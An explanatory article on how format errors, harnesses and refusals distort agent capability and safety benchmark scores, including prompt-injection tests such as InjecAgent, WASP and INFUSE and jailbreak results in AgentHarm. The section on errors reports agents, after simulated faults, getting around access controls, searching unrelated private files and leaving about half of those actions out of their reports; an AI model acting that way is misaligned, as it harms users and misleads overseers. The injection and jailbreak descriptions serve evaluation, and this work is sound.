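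Selection can also distort the estimate for a single model. The estimate is too high if hard tasks cause both formatting mistakes and bad SQL. But a model that breaks the format by explaining its query at length may know SQL better than one that writes a short, wrong query with the right label, and in that case the estimate is too low.

The method fails badly on the household tasks, where 13.1% of runs completed and 13.0% succeeded, so 99% of completed runs were successful. Applying that rate to the 64.1% of runs that ended in Invalid Action would raise the average success rate to about 77%. That estimate is not credible, since GPT-4, by far the best model on these tasks, scored 78%, and 17 of the 19 open models scored 8% or less. Completed household runs are nearly all successes by definition, so their success rate can't be used to estimate how many of the invalid runs would have succeeded.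 The method only works in environments where an agent can complete a run and still fail the task.

An odd ranking can also suggest that a score measured format compliance, and it is easy to check. GPT-4 led in six of AgentBench's eight environments, but GPT-3.5-turbo beat it in databases and web shopping, where many runs ended in Invalid Format. This is weak evidence, because many runs in the card game also ended that way and GPT-4 won there easily.

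### Executing calls whose meaning is clear

A tester who has the raw outputs can replace the assumption about lost runs with evidence. They write a rule that converts certain invalid calls into the actions they plainly express, apply it to every model, and compare the scores with and without it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that a call with a trailing comma in its JSON fails under a strict parser but counts as a normal step under a permissive one.

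The decoding rule must not depend on the right answer. If a model writes an ambiguous date such as `12/11/2026` and the rule picks whichever reading makes the task succeed, the model gets credit for a decision that nobody observed. Setting the rule before looking at the scores is also safer. Some outputs will remain undecodable, such as GPT-4's SQL tutorial with placeholder names, and the tester should report how many.

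When a task needs only one call, the tester can rescore stored outputs without running the model again, as Chen, Chen and Kong did with Qwen3's key names. Rescoring isn't enough for longer tasks, because everything the model writes after a rejected call depends on the rejection, and if the harness ended the run, there is no later output to score. The tester has to continue from the rejected call or repeat the whole run with a more tolerant harness.

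### Rewriting the tools without changing the task

Executing invalid calls can help only when the intended action is clear from the call. An awkward interface may also prevent a model from producing such a call. To detect this, the tester can offer the same actions through a different set of tools and see whether the score changes.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, built a system for doing this automatically. It rewrites a tool schema with one of nine operators, then translates each call the model makes back into the original action. The table shows what the operators do to a thermostat function with the arguments `zone`, `mode` and `temperature`:

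| Operator | Result |
|---|---|
| Merge | One tool covers all thirteen climate functions, and the agent names the function in an argument |
| Split | Each mode gets its own tool, such as `set_thermostat_mode_heat` |
| Nest arguments | The three arguments go inside one object |
| Rename | The tool becomes `climate_set_thermostat` or an arbitrary code such as `fn_1748c5` |
| Strip descriptions | Only names and types remain |
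| Reorder arguments | The temperature comes first |
| Transaction | The agent opens a transaction, sets each argument in a separate call and then commits |
| Reference resolution | The agent looks up an identifier for the zone and passes that instead |
| Schema discovery | The agent has to ask which functions exist before calling one |

The test environment simulates 168 functions across twelve kinds of device and service, including car controls, calendars and robot vacuums. Its 2,748 requests need between one and six calls each. A run succeeds only if the executed actions match the reference exactly, whichever tools the agent used. When a call violates the schema, the agent receives an error and can try again. Before testing any model, Liu, Tan and colleagues replayed known solutions to confirm that the same result was possible under each new schema. About 50,000 of these checks exposed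 three programming errors, which would otherwise have looked like model failures.

They ran nine open-weight models on 32 versions of the schema, and two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 13 of them. Success ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the model and the schema. Both closed models' success rates varied by 32 points between schemas and were lowest when the models had to choose from a large catalogue of tools.

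Changes to a single tool mattered little. Nesting the arguments, removing the descriptions or changing the argument order moved each open model by at most four points. Merging all of a domain's functions into one tool cost the open models between 1 and 79 points. Much also depended on where the merged tool put its arguments. In the flat version, every function's arguments appear as separate fields with the function's name in front. The nested version puts all of them in one shared object, and the union version has one object per function:

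| Model | Original tools | Merged, flat | Merged, nested | Merged, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 83% | 20% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | 75% | 43% | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | 7% | 4% | 3% |

Someone who tested Gemma-4-12B only with flat merged tools would conclude that it couldn't operate a thermostat. The nested results need more caution because, in the paper's example, the shared object lists the arguments of many functions without showing which function each belongs to, so a model may have to guess. The schemas permit the same actions, but they don't all give the model the same information.

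Most of the older models did worst when one action was spread over several calls. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 77% to 28% with transactions and to 7% with schema discovery. Under these schemas, the agent has to carry information from one call to the next as well as use a new notation, so a low score partly reflects how well it carries that information.

To separate the wrong notation from the wrong action, Liu, Tan and colleagues repeated the runs and executed invalid calls whenever they could translate them into an original action. These were the largest gains with flat merged tools:

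| Model | Original tools | Merged, invalid calls rejected | Merged, invalid calls executed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | 7% | 76% | 69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 74% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 36% | 60% | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | 55% | 70% | 15 |

Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's loss disappeared. The usual mistake was to call a function such as `set_thermostat` by its own name instead of through the merged tool. The models named the right action, but the harness didn't accept calls in that form.

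No Qwen3.5 model gained more than two points from this change under any schema, so the problem may be fading in newer models. Gemma-4-12B also gained almost nothing, although it scored 0% with the same merged tools, because it looped until it reached the turn limit. The union version restored 76% of its runs, even though the result of executing its invalid calls suggests that format was not the problem. This is a good reason to try another schema even when rescoring finds nothing.

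Executing invalid calls sometimes lowered the score. With one merged tool for each class of function, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points higher when the harness rejected its invalid calls and let it retry. With schema discovery, Qwen2.5-32B scored 11 points higher that way. Rejection lets the model reconsider a call before any mistake in it becomes permanent. A tester looking for a model's full ability should therefore try both harnesses, one that executes invalid calls and one that rejects them.

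Liu, Tan and colleagues also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks. On multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 73% to 6% with fully merged tools, whereas it had lost only one point in the simulated environment. The two settings differed in their tasks and in how they handled errors. In the benchmark runs, the harness dropped invalid calls without any message or retry. That rule may account for part of the 67-point loss, much as the missing retry lowered scores in AgentBench.

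#### What it took to repair the failures

If a single sentence in the prompt fixes a failure, it's hard to call it a lack of ability. Liu, Tan and colleagues compared several repairs on Qwen3-4B. One was a sentence explaining how to use the new tools, and another used constrained decoding to force the first call to fit the schema. They also trained the model on 2,000 requests, using either supervised examples or reinforcement learning, with the original schema alone or with a mixture of seven schemas. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

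| Schema | Before | One-sentence instruction | Constrained first call | Supervised, original only | Supervised, mixture | Reinforcement, original only | Reinforcement, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 77% | Not needed | 0 | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| Fully merged | 36% | +28 | +29 | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Transaction | 28% | +6 | −11 | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Schema discovery | 7% | +45 | +2 | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

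The instruction reversed most of the drop caused by merging the tools, so by METR's standard that failure was largely spurious. Constraining the first call worked about as well for merged tools and raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 7% to 74%. But it lowered Qwen3.5-4B by 12 points, so it isn't a safe default.

For transactions, by contrast, an instruction helped little, and only training that included the transaction schema produced large gains. More training with the original tools had almost no effect or made results worse. Supervised training on the mixture also lowered the model's score with its original tools by eight points, a loss that reinforcement learning avoided.

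The gains did not carry over to every new interface. In a separate experiment with supervised training, the model improved by 14.6 points on the schemas it had practised and by 8.8 on new combinations of them, but it lost 2.4 points on new kinds of change. On the four existing benchmarks, reinforcement learning added three points on average for practised schemas and 0.3 for the others. These results fit METR's "tradeoff" class better than its "spurious" class, because fixing errors on one interface did not prepare the model for the next.

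How the training environment handled invalid calls also mattered. When Liu, Tan and colleagues trained the model only on transactions and the environment rejected invalid calls, its score with schema discovery rose from 7% to 49%, whether or not the rejections came with an explanation. When the environment executed invalid calls instead, the score stayed at about 8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but they suggest that a model trained in a tolerant environment can perform poorly on a strict test.

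#### How many tasks a schema test needs

A tester can use a sample of the 2,748 requests to find out which schemas cause trouble. Scores from 100 random requests ranked a model's schemas much as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. With 36 requests, the correlation was 0.72.

Checking whether a model can make isolated calls is less reliable, at 0.57. Six of the seven older models followed the schema-discovery procedure in at least 67% of short checks but solved no more than 29% of the actual requests. A few error-free sample calls are therefore poor evidence that format won't affect a benchmark. Running a hundred real tasks under the original schema and under one or two alternatives would be a better use of a small budget.

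### Holding the harness fixed, and varying it

Changing the whole harness takes the most work, because the tester has to connect every task to new software. Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue that models should be compared in one shared harness. They would let benchmarks keep their own tasks and tools but standardise the prompts, memory, parser and environment. They would not require this for products such as Claude Code, which are judged as complete agents.

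Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, built such a harness and moved seven benchmarks into it, including AgentBench. Agents make structured tool calls instead of writing labelled text. The benchmark's own scoring rules stay the same. Two of AgentBench's 2023 models then scored as follows:

| Environment | GPT-3.5 Turbo: original | UniACE | Llama 2 70B: original | UniACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
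| Database | 36.7 | 63.3 | 13.0 | 55.5 |
| Knowledge graph | 25.9 | 58.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 33.7 | 26.9 | 21.3 | 0.6 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 10.5 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Web shopping | 64.1 | 56.5 | 5.6 | 54.9 |
| Web browsing | 20.0 | 24.3 | 19.0 | 0.0 |

The database gains are larger than the estimate from published figures. Llama 2 70B, whose database score in AgentBench was exactly average, rose to 55.5% rather than the estimated 28% or 31%. After reading the transcripts, Zhu, Li and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain largely to fewer parsing failures. But the new harness also changed the prompt, the memory and the handling of errors. Llama 2 averaged 7.9 steps per database task, against 2.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it probably needed several attempts that the original harness would not have allowed. The rerun shows that the old scores greatly understated what both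 models could do with databases, but not how much of the gain came from the format alone.

In the AgentBench paper, Llama 2 did no better overall with 70 billion parameters than with 13 billion. This surprised Liu and colleagues, who repeated the runs, got the same result and suggested that the larger model had seen too little training data. Web shopping scores cast doubt on that explanation, because a lack of training data can't explain why the same model scored 5.6 in one shopping harness and 54.9 in another.

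The shared harness replaced one format with another, which removed some failures but introduced new ones. Llama 2's scores fell to almost zero in the card game and web browsing. The model had no training in tool calls, so it had to write them as JSON from instructions in the prompt. Zhu, Li and colleagues say such models are especially prone to formatting errors.

Newer models were also affected. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7% while GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. Zhu, Li and colleagues observed that GPT-4o's longer replies could delay a call or break its format. A model classified 37.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures in the shared harness as parsing failures. On the database tasks, Qwen3-235B scored 53.7%, slightly below Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that is much weaker on most tests. Qwen3 may be worse at these particular tasks,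 but a poor fit with the harness seems at least as likely.

Using the same harness for every model makes a comparison controlled, but it can still favor one model, because the call format may match that model's training and not another's. The safest comparison would use several harnesses and check whether the ranking holds in each.

Harnesses can differ in ways that don't involve format. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three agent designs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. One alternated between reasoning and acting, another split the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third wrote a full plan before acting. Five models attempted 139 questions three times with each design.

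The largest gap between designs was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. Opus gained more from the structured designs on these questions than the smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the design. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was six points.

A software fault made some runs crash before they produced an answer, mostly with Claude models in the two designs with a planning step. Leaving those runs out instead of counting them as wrong increases the gap for Opus from 14 points to 28, but on the easier questions it shrinks the gap from 13 points to 3. Leaving them out also creates the same selection problem as in the database estimate, since the runs that crashed may have involved harder questions.

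The designs also had different tools. The simplest had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. The study shows that a score can depend heavily on the harness, but planning, tools and format may all have contributed to the differences in score. A review by Albayaydh and colleagues found that extra scaffolding doesn't consistently make agents more reliable. To attribute a gap to format, a tester needs the invalid-call rate in each harness as well as the score.

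Changing the harness can also change which pages the agent sees. In UniACE, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 24.5% of the Berkeley leaderboard's search questions with live web access and 59.0% with saved copies of the reference pages. Some live pages had disappeared or blocked the agent, so a tester should check the environment before attributing failures to the model or the parser.

### Which published scores measured format?

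The tests lead to different verdicts on results described so far:

| Result | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBench's database average of 13.0% | Mostly format | 61% of failed runs ended in Invalid Format with no retry, and two models did far better with structured calls |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B's 7% with merged tools | Mostly format | Executing its invalid calls recovered 69 of the 70 lost points |
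| The lead of commercial over open models in AgentBench | Partly format | Invalid formats and actions make up over half of the gap in completed runs, but confusion about the task can also cause invalid actions |
| GPT-5's 88.0% on Aider's exercises | Partly format | Perfect formatting could have added at most 8.4 of the missing 12.0 points |
| AgentBench's operating-system average of 10.8% | Not format | Only 0.9% of runs ended in an invalid call |
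| GPT-4o's 20% of invalid calls in CostBench | Not format | 318 of the 319 invalid calls had the right form but came too early |
| GPT-5's 15.0% on tasks with twenty dependent functions | Not format | The usual error was a wrong or outdated value in a correct call |
| AgentBench's household average of 13.0% | Undetermined | The published figures can't separate bad wording from confusion |
| Llama 2 70B's 5.6 in AgentBench's web shopping | Undetermined | A new harness raised it to 54.9, but changed much more than the format |
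| The rise from 19% to 78% in LifelongAgentBench | Undetermined | The examples taught both the task and the format |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead of GPT-4o on τ-bench retail | Undetermined | The order depends on the harness, and nobody has published invalid-call rates for both |

The verdict "mostly format" covers both an error and how the harness responds to it, so it includes the lack of a retry in AgentBench's database tasks.

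GPT-4o's premature calls in CostBench were not formatting errors, but a different interface might still have prevented them. In one of their smaller experiments, Liu, Tan and colleagues showed Qwen3-4B only the actions permitted at each moment, and its success rate rose by 8.8 points. When they replaced one lookup with a chain of three, it fell by 86.1 points. Hiding tools that won't work yet makes sense if the only goal is to get the trip booked, but a test of whether an agent can keep track of its own progress should leave the full list of tools in place.

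The undetermined results need further checks. For web shopping, the tester could keep AgentBench's original prompt and change only the parser. For the household tasks, someone needs to read the rejected commands in the logs and sort them by likely cause. Naming the right object in the wrong words suggests a format problem, while trying to pick up something that isn't in the room suggests that the agent has lost track of its surroundings.

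## Testing whether a safety result measured format compliance

Formatting failures lower a model's score on a capability test, but they can make it look safer on a safety test, because a harmful tool call has no effect if it is too malformed to run.

Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in each of 100 hotel reviews that the travel agent reads. The agent tries to obey 60 of the instructions and ignores 40, but half of its attempts are malformed. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the agent carries out the planted instruction, is then 30%, although the agent tried to obey in 60% of cases. If the scorer counts every case without a valid harmful call as a refusal, the refusal rate is 70% instead of 40%.

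Leaving out the malformed outputs only partly corrects this. It removes 30 failed attempts to obey and none of the cases in which the agent ignored the instruction, so the ASR becomes 30 out of 70, or 43%. More generally, let $a$ be the share of cases in which the agent tries to obey, $f_o$ the share of those outputs that are valid, and $f_d$ the share of the other outputs that are valid. The ASR among valid outputs is

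$$\text{ASR}_{\text{valid}} = \frac{a f_o}{a f_o + (1-a) f_d}.$$

This equals $a$ only if $f_o = f_d$ (or if $a$ is 0 or 1). It is too low if harmful calls are harder to format than ordinary answers, and too high if the model tends to abandon the format when it refuses.

### Two attack success rates from the same outputs

Zhan and colleagues published enough InjecAgent results to compare the two rates. They tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases, made by pairing each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions. In 510 cases, the attacker wanted the agent to take a single harmful action, such as making a payment. In the other 544, the attacker wanted the agent to retrieve private data and then send it to them.

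About 30% of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 drafted lacked a detail that the tool required, such as a currency. An agent would have had to ask for the missing detail and would have seemed to resist the attack, so Zhan and colleagues added these details by hand.

The valid rate is the share of outputs left after removing broken formats, needless repeats of the user's tool call and replies without real content. It links the two attack success rates:

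$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \text{valid rate} \times \text{ASR}_{\text{valid}}.$$

For Llama 2 70B, this gives 45.1% × 86.9% = 39.2%. The table shows eight of the 30 agents under the basic attack, where rank 1 is the easiest to attack:

| Agent | Valid rate | ASR, valid outputs | Rank | ASR, all outputs | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 24.1% | 87.4% | 1 | 21.1% | 8 (tied) |
| Llama 2 70B | 45.1% | 86.9% | 2 | 39.2% | 1 |
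| Llama 2 13B | 1.7% | 50.0% | 5 | 0.9% | 30 |
| Nous-Mixtral-SFT | 73.9% | 49.8% | 6 | 36.8% | 2 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 98.8% | 23.6% | 17 | 23.3% | 5 |
| Claude 2 | 59.8% | 11.4% | 25 | 6.8% | 21 (tied) |
| GPT-4, function calling | 99.9% | 6.6% | 27 | 6.6% | 23 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.8% | 3.3% | 30 | 1.4% | 29 |

Prompted GPT-4 moves from 17th to fifth in the ranking, although its own rate barely changes, because most of the agents above it produced many invalid outputs. Llama 2 13B moves from fifth to last, so someone who counted every output would call it the safest of the 30 agents. Its 50.0% rate on valid outputs is also weak evidence, since it comes from only about 18 outputs and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 71%.

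The true attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many of the invalid outputs were failed attempts to follow the attacker's instructions. If none were, the true rate is the ASR over all outputs. If all were, it is that ASR plus the share of outputs that were invalid. The possible range is 23.3% to 24.5% for prompted GPT-4, 6.8% to 47.0% for Claude 2, and 0.9% to 99.2% for Llama 2 13B.

Models with better general ratings had higher valid rates, but low capability can't fully explain the invalid outputs. Llama 2 13B and Claude 2 could follow the format until the retrieved text contained an attack. When the text was harmless, all of Llama 2 13B's outputs and 98.0% of Claude 2's were valid.

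Some of the invalid outputs may be malformed attempts at harmful calls, because obeying the attacker requires a call, while a harmless reply requires only a final answer. Others may be refusals in ordinary prose. In one example, Claude 2 retrieves the user's payment details, then apologises and declines to send them, without writing "Action" or "Final Answer". Zhan and colleagues present this as a failed attack, but a parser that strictly applied their format rule would classify it as invalid. Excluding such refusals would make Claude 2 look less safe than it was.

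They also repeated the single-action attacks with a shorter ReAct prompt from LangChain. Llama 2 13B's ASR over all outputs rose from 1.2% to 20.6%, while its ASR among valid outputs fell from 60.0% to 32.8%. These figures imply that the share of valid outputs rose from about 2% to 63%, which explains why the overall ASR rose even though attacks succeeded less often among valid outputs.

### GPT-4 with and without function calling

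The best-known comparison in InjecAgent is between two versions of GPT-4. The reinforced attack adds a stock phrase urging the agent to obey.

| GPT-4 agent | Valid rate, basic attack | ASR, valid outputs | Valid rate, reinforced attack | ASR, valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 98.8% | 23.6% | 99.4% | 47.0% |
| Function calling | 99.9% | 6.6% | 100.0% | 7.1% |

The function-calling agent obeyed the attacker less often. Parsing failures can't explain this drop, because both agents nearly always produced valid outputs and the rates exclude the few that were invalid.

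Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents fine-tuned for tool use are more resilient than prompted ones. But their list of model versions gives gpt-4-0613 for both agents, so the comparison doesn't show what fine-tuning does. The same model behaved differently in two set-ups. (For GPT-3.5, the model version changed as well.)

Several things differed between the set-ups:

- With function calling, a tool's result normally arrives in a separate message. The ReAct prompt puts it in the same long message as the user's request and the instructions, which may make a planted instruction harder to tell apart from a real one.
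- The ReAct prompt tells the agent to work autonomously and to help as much as it can, though it also warns against risky calls.
- The prompted agent has to write a thought before each action.
- The prompted agent's record already contains a thought written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which explains the first tool call.

Prompt wording can have a large effect on ASR even when the outputs are valid. With the shorter prompt, the ASR for single-action attacks among valid outputs fell from 34.3% to 0.2% for Platypus2-70B and rose from 13.9% to 78.4% for StripedHyena-7B. GPT-4 changed much less, from 14.7% to 11.0%. A tester could find the cause of a drop in ASR by changing one of the four differences at a time.

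Later work gives only partial answers. *Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour et al., 2024) reran the basic single-action attacks on four newer models and excluded invalid outputs. The attack success rate was 9.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 30.3% for Mixtral, 57.5% for Llama 3 and 70.5% for Llama 3.1. The rates varied widely, but all four were prompted agents, so the results don't show whether function calling would protect them.

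*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on command-line agents, provides the closest recent comparison. Its main harness accepts one shell command per turn. The researchers took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded in that harness and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, which have structured tools. The attack succeeded again in 102 cases (22.4%).

The replay had no control, which makes this apparently large protective effect hard to interpret. Each original case ran only once, and some attacks that succeeded once would fail on a second try even in the same harness. The replay also left out attacks that had failed at first but might have worked with structured tools.

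Lower ability could also explain part of the drop. GPT-4o-mini completed the user's task in 20.5% of the Claude Code replays and 13.6% of the Codex ones, compared with 62.6% of all attacked runs in the original harness. The mix of tasks differed, but an agent that fails most user tasks may also fail at the attacker's tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed about as many user tasks in Claude Code as in the original harness, yet the attack succeeded again in only seven of its 25 cases.

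### Refusals and missing calls in cyber tests

Evaluators also draw safety conclusions from tests of dangerous skills, where a low score is reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute checked such scores by analysing 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting cybersecurity tasks. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, in which the agent has to find a hidden string, the "flag", in a practice system. Two developers released the models between February 2024 and May 2025, and the institute's report identifies the models only by codes such as A1 and B4.

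The logs contained a negligible number of parsing errors, but models B1, B2 and B3 included a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages. The harness expected a call in every message and told the model to continue whenever there was none. These models often stopped working on a task and declared it impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress without calling another tool. The Institute thinks a different system prompt or reminder might raise the call rates.

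In about 30% of model B4's runs, nearly every message was a refusal, usually submitted through the tool meant for the flag. B4 called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Those calls would all parse and fit the schema, so B4's tool-call rate looked almost perfect. Only someone who read the submitted text could tell that the model was refusing.

How much this lowered B4's score depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. The Institute counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If B4 had refused each attempt with an independent probability of 30%, it would have refused all ten about six times in a million, and its score would hardly have changed. If it had refused every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it could not have solved any of those. The second pattern is more likely, because B4 made almost no use of its two main tools in seven of ten unsolved tasks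 that the Institute examined closely. The Institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never attempted.

In AgentBench, the harness rejected many actions because of their form. In this study, the form was almost always right, but missing calls and calls that contained a refusal distorted the results. The two studies used different tasks and harnesses, so comparing them doesn't establish a trend. Still, a parsing-error rate near zero doesn't show that a model attempted the task.

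### Separating refusal from ability

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures refusal and ability separately. Its 110 basic tasks, expanded to 440 with variations, are openly harmful user requests, such as ordering a forged passport. Each task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. Fixed rules award most of the points for the steps the agent completed, and a language model separately judges whether the agent refused.

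The results show what each model did with the plain request and with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training:

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refused | Harm score, jailbreak | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |

Claude scored low on plain requests because of refusals. When the jailbreak worked, it scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, almost the same as its 82% on their harmless counterparts. Refusals explain very little of Gemini's missing points under the jailbreak. Assuming refused runs scored zero, Gemini earned about 58% of the points on the remaining runs, so most of the missing points were due to steps it failed to complete.

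Interface faults affected AgentHarm too. Gemini's interface returned an error for calls without arguments, so Andriushchenko and colleagues left about 16% of the tasks out of Gemini's results. Scoring those tasks as zero would have cut Gemini's jailbreak result from 56.1% to about 47% and made the model look safer. The Llama 3.1 models often made syntax errors in their calls, which the researchers tried to prevent with a special prompt.

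AgentHarm also gives a reason to doubt that writing out thoughts made the prompted GPT-4 easier to attack. Adding ReAct instructions to agents with native tool calls made them refuse more often. On plain requests, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 61.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 85.2% to 93.2%. The evidence is indirect, because the harmful requests came from the user, not from text the agent had retrieved.

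Web-agent tests also need to separate refusals from failures of ability. *SafeArena* (2025) had a language model check each run only for refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 57.6% of the harmful requests, which helps explain why it completed fewer of them than other models did. Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused, so when it didn't complete a harmful task, it was probably unable to.

Some researchers combine harmless and harmful results in a single number. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of the score on harmless tasks, $B$, and one minus the harm score, $H$:

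$$HS = \frac{2B(1-H)}{B + 1 - H}.$$

An agent that can't write any calls rightly gets zero, but the measure can still reward a lack of ability. Suppose two agents never refuse, and each completes harmless and harmful tasks at the same rate $c$. Then $HS = 2c(1-c)$, which is 0.32 for an agent that completes 80% of its tasks and 0.48 for one that completes 40%. The weaker agent gets the better score even though neither refuses harmful tasks. The paper also reports refusals and the scores on tasks that weren't refused, which are more informative than the combined score.

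Conditional rates can mislead in the opposite direction. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports how often harm followed when a model answered a harmful request with a call. The rate for Mistral-7B was 100%, though the paper notes that this comes from only 23 calls. The confidence interval, 85.7% to 100%, still suggests that calls from this model usually led to harm. But readers could not work out the overall risk without knowing how many requests produced no call, and why.

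### Attacks that fail before they finish

An agent can accept an attacker's instruction and then fail to complete it. WASP, a 2025 benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues, plants such instructions on imitation Reddit and GitLab pages. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that WASP distinguishes partial progress on the attacker's goal from completion.

If 60 of 100 attacks divert an agent but only 15 reach their goal, the agent resisted 40 attacks and lacked the capability to complete the other 45. A more capable model that was diverted just as often could complete all 60, a risk that would be hidden by reporting only the 15.

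Later papers often quote WASP without distinguishing partial from completed attacks. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), for example, gives attack success rates between 16% and 86% without saying which kind they refer to. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) ran the benchmark with a tool-calling agent and found rates of 36.1–61.1% on Reddit and 14.6–29.2% on GitLab, depending on the model. Readers can't compare the two papers' figures without knowing what counted as a success in each.

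Other agents may never have read the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that one of WASP's user tasks, commenting on a GitLab issue, doesn't require reading the issue's description, which contains the attack. Its researchers changed the task so that the right comment depended on the description.

*ceLLMate* (2025) avoided the problem differently. To test a sandbox that restricts what a browser agent can do, its developers wrote scripts that carried out the attacker's 12 GitLab goals directly, so the result didn't depend on the agent's competence. This is a good way to test a defence that blocks actions, but it can't show how often a model would obey the attacker.

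Limits on length and cost have a similar effect to clumsiness. In *Heads of Security* (2026), a run ends if it exceeds its token limit, and the scorer marks both the user's task and the attack as failed. A defence that made agents wordier could therefore seem to prevent attacks. A reader who looked at both numbers would be warned by the drop in completed user tasks.

In INFUSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models, at 3.2%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this "should not be read as robustness", because a cost cap had cut runs short. Sonnet refused in only 1.0% of runs, though this was the highest refusal rate of any model. The 3.2% is based on a language-model judge's verdicts. An automatic check for traces of the attack, such as altered credentials, gave 11.4%, and six models had lower rates on that check.

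However, weak agents aren't always safe. Llama 3.2 3B completed only 13.8% of the user's tasks in attacked runs, the lowest share in INFUSE, yet attacks succeeded in 29.9% of its runs, the third-highest rate. One likely reason is that an attack may need only one command, while the user's task needs many, so a low score on long tasks is poor evidence that an agent can't do harm.

### What agents do after an error

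Errors can also make agents behave less safely. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents ordinary tasks with no attacker and simulated faults such as missing files, denied permissions and 404 errors. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent took at least one action graded medium or high in severity, such as getting around an access control or searching through unrelated private files. The same grading found only one such action in 406 successful runs without a fault. The agents left about half of the unsafe actions out of their final reports.

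This bears only indirectly on invalid calls, because in every simulated fault the agent had written a usable call and the environment had returned an error. A rejected call might also lead an agent to look for risky workarounds, since many harnesses return an error message and the task is still unfinished. But an agent can usually fix a rejected call by rewriting it, which doesn't help when a file is missing. Some scenarios also offered tempting shortcuts, such as administrator rights that needed no password.

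The 64.9% is therefore not an estimate of what happens after a rejected call. To get one, a tester could reject a fixed share of correct calls in the same environment and compare the agent's behaviour with runs in which the harness accepted every call. In the meantime, it makes sense to keep scoring a run after an invalid call instead of recording the case as safe.

### A checklist for reading a safety result

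1. Look for the valid rate. Without it, a low ASR could mean that the agent resisted or that its calls never ran.
2. Work out the ASR over all outputs and among valid outputs. If they differ much, add the share of invalid outputs to the first one to see how high the true rate could be.
3. Find out how the scorer treats malformed calls, crashes and runs that hit a limit. If it counts them as safe, the result is too favourable.
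4. Check whether someone counted refusals by reading the text. Some refusals are inside valid calls, and some missing calls aren't refusals.
5. Compare the agent's scores on harmful tasks with its scores on similar harmless ones, in the same harness.
6. Make sure that the agent had to read the planted text, and look for separate counts of attacks that began and attacks that finished.
7. Check how many outputs a conditional rate is based on. Llama 2 13B's 50.0% came from about 18.
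8. Check whether the agent was free to decline, since a harness that forces a tool call can turn a refusal into a harmful action.
9. Treat the result as a fact about the model in that harness. The same version of GPT-4 had an ASR of 47.0% in one set-up and 7.1% in another.

### Which published safety results measured format?

| Result | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B's ASR of 0.9% in InjecAgent | Not evidence of safety | 98.3% of its outputs were invalid |
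| Prompted GPT-4's ASR of 23.6% in InjecAgent | Not format | 98.8% of its outputs were valid |
| The lower ASR of GPT-4 with function calling | Not format, but the cause is unknown | Both agents' outputs were nearly all valid, and several parts of the set-up changed |
| Claude 2's ASR of 11.4% in InjecAgent | Undetermined | The true rate could be anywhere from 6.8% to 47.0% |
| B4's score on the UK cyber tasks | Partly refusal | The model refused throughout about 30% of its runs, in valid calls |
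| The scores of B1, B2 and B3 on the same tasks | Undetermined | Missing calls could reflect the prompt, giving up or a lack of ability |
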